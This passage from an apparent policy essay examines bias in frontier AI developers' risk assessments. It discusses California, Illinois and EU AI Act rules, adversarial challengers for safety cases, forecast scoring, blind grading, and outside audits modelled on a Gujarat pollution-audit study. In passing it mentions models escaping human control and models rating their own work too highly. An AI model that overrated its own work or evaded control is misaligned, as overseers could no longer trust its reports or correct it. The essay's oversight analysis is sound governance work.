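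The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks, unless they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but biased claim meets the good-faith requirement, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable. The rule covers only what a developer says about its own models, so a company could still exaggerate the danger from a rival's.

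Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a developer can disregard dangerous information that its model gives out if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A company therefore can't claim that its model's instructions for making a weapon add no risk just because a competitor's chatbot would provide them too.

### Registration in California and evaluation in Europe

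AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would originally have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to it. A register would help companies find auditors and might expose the worst ones. But in Gujarat, where the regulator could strike off certified auditors, 29% of their readings were still falsely favourable. Unless someone rechecks auditors' work, a regulator may never learn which of them should be struck off.

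The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model if documents from the developer don't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a risk to the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

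Since the Commission chooses the experts, a company can't replace them after an unwelcome report. The Commission could also apply the same tests to several companies' models, which would help correct the companies' estimates of one another. However, the Act allows the Commission to evaluate models but doesn't require it to do so regularly. A developer that thinks an evaluation is unlikely has little reason to change its behaviour. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that engineers would repeat one in five of their readings.

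### A separate team that argues against the developer

An outside auditor can miss a flaw in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) if its writers never thought of the flaw and nobody is trying to find it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose that developers use challengers, inside and outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. They think challengers are well placed to counter the biases of the team that built the system.

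Small errors in a developer's confidence can add up to a large one. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that had seven parts, all of which had to be true. By their arithmetic, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion, if the parts are independent (0.993^7 is about 0.95). If wishful thinking has raised the team's confidence in each part from 97% to 99.3%, the conclusion deserves only 81% confidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several independent arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence.

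A challenger could find the weak parts, but the two sides' biases won't necessarily cancel out. They nearly did in both of the experiments by Moore and colleagues with buyers' and sellers' agents, where the midpoint between the two groups' average private valuations was within about $300,000 of the experts' $14 million. But the agents had the same information and equal standing, and the experimenters had given them mirror-image roles. Challengers at an AI company will rarely have all these advantages.

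The next table shows what happens without them. The true risk from a developer's system is 10%, but the safety team puts it at 5%. An executive averages the team's estimate with the challengers', sometimes giving one side more weight. The executive also overrates the rival's risk, as in the worked example for the deployment rule, and so puts the risk of waiting at 8% when it is really 6%.

| Challengers' position | Their estimate | Weight they get | Executive's estimate | Decision |
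|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the safety team's | 15% | 50% | 10% | Hold |
| Lower status | 15% | 25% | 7.5% | Deploy |
| Poor access to evidence | 8% | 50% | 6.5% | Deploy |
| Stronger bias than the safety team's | 25% | 50% | 15% | Hold |

If the challengers have lower status or poor access, either is enough to make the executive deploy wrongly. Challengers strongly biased towards finding danger prevent that mistake in this case, but they would also make the company hold back when waiting was riskier. An executive who had chosen the challengers could also cite their existence as proof that the company had considered every objection.

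A company could reduce these problems by giving challengers the same documents as the safety team, letting them report directly to the board, and letting outsiders choose them. Barrett and colleagues recommend using some challengers from outside the developer. These challengers would have less to lose by objecting but would probably know less about the system.

The challengers should also question what the company believes about its rivals. If they attack only the argument that the company's own system is safe, they may correct the company's estimate of its own risk but not its estimate of a rival's. Someone would have to argue that the rival's safeguards are better than they look. Writing an essay from the other side's point of view didn't reduce negotiators' bias, but a separate person assigned to defend the rival might.

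Barrett and colleagues also suggest using AI models in place of human experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. The models would make separate estimates and then revise them, in a version of the Delphi method. Other people could repeat the procedure and see the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be biased, though, and models can rate their own work too highly. A developer that used this method should at least include models from other companies.

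### Checks that a company can run by itself

Companies can also change how they reach their own judgements. Experiments support some of these changes, but none of that evidence comes from decisions to deploy a frontier model.

| Check | Evidence so far | Use at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing release criteria in advance | Little direct evidence | Safety frameworks do part of this |
| Recording forecasts and scoring them later | Reveals overplacement, but may not cure it | Mostly a proposal |
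| Hiding the developer's name from graders | Good for negotiators, untested on AI staff | Anthropic hid most model names from its AI grader in 2025 |
| Giving a veto to people without shares | Weak, since people on fixed fees were still biased | Anthropic's Trust must approve some reports |

Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. Suppose a company decides not to release a model if more than 2% of attempts to misuse it succeed, and 2.6% then succeed. The company has to withhold the model, improve the safeguards or openly change the rule. Without the rule, it could sincerely judge 2.6% to be low. But a written threshold does little if the company can reinterpret it, as Anthropic did when it clarified its definition of automated research a week before the date of METR's assessment. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues studied also benefited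 little from settling on their own figures before seeing the company's, though that is a different kind of commitment.

Recorded forecasts could show whether a developer tends to err in its own favour, as they did for the students whom Benoît and colleagues tested. A developer can't score its estimates of catastrophe this way, because that would require many catastrophes. It could instead predict how often its safeguards will fail in the month after release, or whether a rival will release a comparable model within six months. Forecasts about rivals are especially useful because they test *h*, the chance that a rival gets ahead if the developer waits.

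Detecting a moderate bias would take many forecasts. Suppose a developer repeatedly gives rivals a 72% chance of beating it to some milestone, when the true chance is 60%. If 12 of 20 such forecasts come true, that is weak evidence of bias, because 12 or fewer would come true about 17% of the time even if 72% were accurate. For 60 or fewer out of 100, the chance would be less than 1%. Companies could collect enough forecasts sooner by pooling their records. Scoring might also make forecasters more careful, but the students made their forecasts only once, so their results don't show that.

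Hiding the developer's name from the staff who grade models' answers has the best experimental support, which comes from the negotiators who read the case before learning which side they were on. Staff may still recognise their own model's style, and they can't judge a whole safety programme blind. But a safety claim also rests on many smaller judgements, such as whether an answer is dangerous or a test result is a false alarm, and hiding the name for these would take little extra work.

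A veto for people without shares would limit the influence of money, but not of loyalty to the company. It would probably work better if its holders had also taken no part in building the system and could hear directly from challengers. They could stop a deployment that the company should not have approved, but they couldn't approve one that it had wrongly rejected.

### Objections to outside audits

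Very few people can audit a frontier developer well. The CNBC article describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. If a lottery had only three qualified groups to choose from, a company could easily become friendly with all of them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage because less specialised teams could rerun them. The engineers in Gujarat came from colleges and rechecked only a fifth of the readings. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor takes a long time to learn a client's business.

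An AI audit is harder to recheck than a waste water audit. Two honest teams should get roughly similar results when they measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but their estimates of the chance that the model will escape human control may differ widely. Paying auditors to agree could therefore encourage them to guess what the other team will say. An AI scheme could tie pay to the parts of an audit that a second team can measure, and publish the disagreements about the rest.

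Where rechecks are possible, even a few can deter an auditor from slanting its findings. Suppose an audit contains 20 checkable findings and the auditor made five of them too favourable. A second team that rechecks four findings chosen at random has a 72% chance of including at least one of the five.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Anthropic says it can't publish some of the evidence because it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial information. That is a good reason to let evaluators see it privately, and Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises. But the public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so it matters even more who chose the evaluator. A regulator with the right to read the full report could check the redactions without publishing any secrets.

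Evaluators that take no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. A nonprofit that studies frontier models might not be invited back after a harsh report, so its position resembles that of an auditor in Gujarat who feared losing a client. But the nonprofit also has a reason to protect its reputation for honesty, because a company that wants public trust gains little from an evaluator nobody believes. A legal right of access, or an appointment that the company can't end early, would protect evaluators better. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to the necessary materials, but only once the developer has hired them.

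Audits can also delay a launch, and a careful developer may fear that a rival will get ahead in the meantime. The delay raises *h* if only one developer waits for an audit, but it need not change who is ahead if every developer has to wait about as long. This favours legal requirements over voluntary promises, though rivals in other countries might not be covered. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, by which time Anthropic had newer ones. Evaluators who already work inside a company could shorten such delays by following a model through its training instead of starting when it is finished.

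The cost of the audits is a smaller obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. No comparable calculation exists for AI, but even a very thorough audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could use it to assign and pay the auditors. This would copy the two features of the Gujarat reform most conspicuously missing from the American arrangements, and companies would not have to share more secrets than they already show to evaluators they choose themselves.
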